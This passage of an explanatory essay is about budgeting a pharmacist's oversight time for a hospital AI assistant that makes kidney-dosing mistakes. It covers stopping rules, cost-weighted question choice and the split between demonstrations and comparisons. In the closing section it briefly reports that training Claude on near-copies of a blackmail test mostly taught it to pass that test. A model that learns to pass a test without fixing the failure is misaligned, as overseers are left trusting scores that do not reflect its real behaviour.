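In the bottom two rows, labels do so little better than diagnosis that the choice hardly matters, and neither is a good use of 30 hours. If the pharmacist believes that the cause is nearly impossible to find, or that any fix will work only for metformin, she should ask for a temporary block on these replies and spend most of the time on another failure.

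The decision to label rambling is harder to overturn. If each rating took twelve minutes instead of one, labels would still remove about 7%, and diagnosis 4.5%. Diagnosis would remove more only if a single cause produced all the rambling and she had at least a 63% chance of finding it. A line in the prompt that asks for thorough answers could be such a cause, so it is worth deleting that line in a test copy before she starts rating.

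### When to stop a diagnosis

A person searching for a cause can always think of one more thing to try, so the team should agree on a time limit for each check before starting it, and on a limit of 30 hours for the whole diagnosis.

The chance of success also changes as checks fail. If the tablet prompt isn't the cause, the other two checks have a 20% chance of success. If the reward model isn't the cause either, the last check has a 14% chance and would take 20 hours. On average, it would prevent about 26 kidney mistakes a week. Spending the same 20 hours on more labels for rambling would prevent about 490 rambling replies. Continuing makes sense only if a kidney mistake is worse than about 19 rambling replies, so the pharmacist would probably go on, though she should stop if the mistake were less serious.

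Each suspected cause also needs a test that could refute it. Before deleting the line from the tablet prompt, the team writes down which result would rule out the line as the main cause. It might take ten questions that each produce the mistake half the time. If about five still go wrong without the line, the line is not the main cause. If none does, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a deletion that had no effect would give that result only about once in a thousand tries.

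*Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the closest published method to a stopping rule of this kind, although it concerns images and not the oversight of AI. A program begins with an uncertain reading of an image and asks questions to decide among 33 hypotheses. It works in two stages:

1. It asks the question with the largest expected drop in uncertainty per unit of cost.
2. Once one hypothesis is likely enough, it asks whatever best separates that hypothesis from the average of all the others, again per unit of cost. If the leading hypothesis changes or loses support, this confirmation starts again.

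The pharmacist's team can use the same procedure. If each check gives a definite answer, checking the tablet prompt yields about 0.41 bits of information per hour, compared with 0.04 for the reward model and 0.02 for the training examples, so the team checks the prompt first. If the prompt seems to be the cause, the team copies the suspicious line into the desktop version. The mistake should then appear there too, which the team would not expect if the cause were one of the others.

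Sometimes the team can't tell two possible causes of a mistake apart. The old training examples may ignore kidney function, and the reward model may have learned from ratings by the same hurried colleagues. If every test the team has time for would give the same result for both causes, the pharmacist should go back to labeling, because labels can make the mistake less common even if nobody knows its cause.

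By then, labels may work much better than they would have at the start, because a failed diagnosis usually leaves a set of questions that often produce the mistake. If ten hours remain, she can rate 300 replies. Those ratings would remove about 41% of the mistakes if the replies come from varied questions that produce the mistake half the time, compared with 2% if the replies are chosen at random.

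### Choosing the next question by its cost

Researchers have developed several methods for getting the most information from a person's time. Nearly all of them divide the information expected from a question by the time it takes to answer.

Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, turns this into a simple rule for choosing between a quick question and a richer one. The richer question is worth asking only if

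information from the richer question / information from the quick one > cost of the richer question / cost of the quick one

By this rule, a critique that takes six times as long as a rating has to provide more than six times as much information. The marked passages that CH-Wang and colleagues collected added 9% to the time for a comparison, so they had to add only a little more than 9% to the information.

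Burnat's quick question asks the person to compare two options, while the richer one asks them to adjust one feature of an option until that option is exactly as good as another. For the pharmacist, the richer question might be "At what eGFR would this dose stop being acceptable?" If the answer could be any whole number from 15 to 78, finding it would take six yes-or-no questions, all answered correctly, so asking for the number directly is better if it takes her less than six times as long as one yes-or-no question. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort than comparisons.

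In simulations, Burnat's program still used mostly comparisons. Adjustments made up 20% of its questions on an easy problem and 35% on a hard one. On the hard problems, mixing the two led to better final decisions than using either kind of question alone.

In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) let a simulated robot choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no verdicts. When all four cost the same, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. When the researchers set the costs at 20, 15, 10 and 5, respectively, it asked for more yes-or-no verdicts. Across the tasks, it learned more on average than robots that used only one kind of feedback or followed a fixed order.

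Those figures are assumptions, not measured times. The program also divides information by the logarithm of the assumed time, which understates how much longer slower kinds of feedback take. A demonstration is assumed to take four times as long as a verdict, but the program ranks it higher once it provides about 1.9 times as much information. A team that plans in hours should divide by the hours themselves.

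Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, whose word experiment used measured times, found that the ratio of information between one kind of question and another stayed roughly constant as their program learned. A short trial at the start may therefore be enough to choose a format, at least among similar kinds of labels. The result also depends on the person answering, because the richer questions lost much of their advantage when her answers were noisier.

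Other methods choose which replies the expert should see. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, prove that the best policy sends her a reply when

chance that she would change it > a + b × cost of her review

The right a and b depend on her budget and on how many unnecessary reviews she will accept. If a is 10% and b is 5% per minute, a reply that takes two minutes to review needs at least a 20% chance of requiring a change to be worth reviewing, and one that takes twelve minutes needs 70%. On four sets of reasoning and factual questions, the method balanced cost, unnecessary reviews and missed errors better than asking a language model to pick which replies to review.

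This formula counts every change equally, so fixing a misplaced comma counts as much as fixing a dangerous dose. The pharmacist could correct for this by multiplying the chance of a change by the harm it would prevent. Nobody reviews the replies the method skips, so she would also never learn what it missed, which is another reason to keep the random samples at both ends of the plan.

The best split between demonstrations and comparisons depends on the size of the budget. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tried different splits of 100 to 20,000 training examples in over 1,000 training runs. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, the best mixtures contained up to three comparisons per demonstration. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000,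 three-quarters of them demonstrations.

These models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters and had not yet learned to follow instructions. A few demonstrations taught them the expected form of an answer. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved results on mathematics by 15–20% over spending it all on comparisons. The hospital's assistant already writes well-formed replies, so it probably needs fewer demonstrations.

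Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price of demonstrations relative to comparisons. At most of the prices they tried, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations and then spend the rest of the budget on comparisons. They didn't test the pharmacist's situation, in which each demonstration takes twenty minutes and she has time for only sixty of them.

None of these methods can divide the 70 hours among labels, diagnosis and an audit. Most of them measure information about what the expert wants, while a diagnosis provides information about why the model fails, and nobody has a way to convert one into the other. The pharmacist can use these methods to choose the questions within each block of time, but she still needs the break-even rule and her own judgment to decide how long each block should be.

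### Signs of a badly spent budget

The clearest warning is a test score that improves while results on held-out cases stay the same. Suppose the mistake disappears from the metformin questions the team used in its search but still appears in nearly half of the 150 new questions. The fix works only for metformin. Similarly, training Claude on near-copies of Anthropic's blackmail test mostly taught it to pass that test. The team should record both results side by side from the beginning, because people are less inclined to look at the new questions when the score on the familiar ones is rising.

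The same failure returning in the next model is also a bad sign. It suggests that the team fixed a symptom rather than the cause, or that the cause had already spread into the training examples, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The hospital can check for this without using much of the pharmacist's time by running its eGFR questions on every new version and having an AI model flag suspicious replies. The pharmacist needs to read only the flagged replies and a few of the others. If the developers have trained on the questions, she has to write new ones.

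The easiest way to waste the budget is to have no labels left at the end. When a diagnosis seems close to success, the team will be tempted to spend some of the last 15 hours on it. If they spend ten, the pharmacist can rate only 150 random replies. Even if none contains the kidney mistake, the true rate may still be 2%, the same as when she started.
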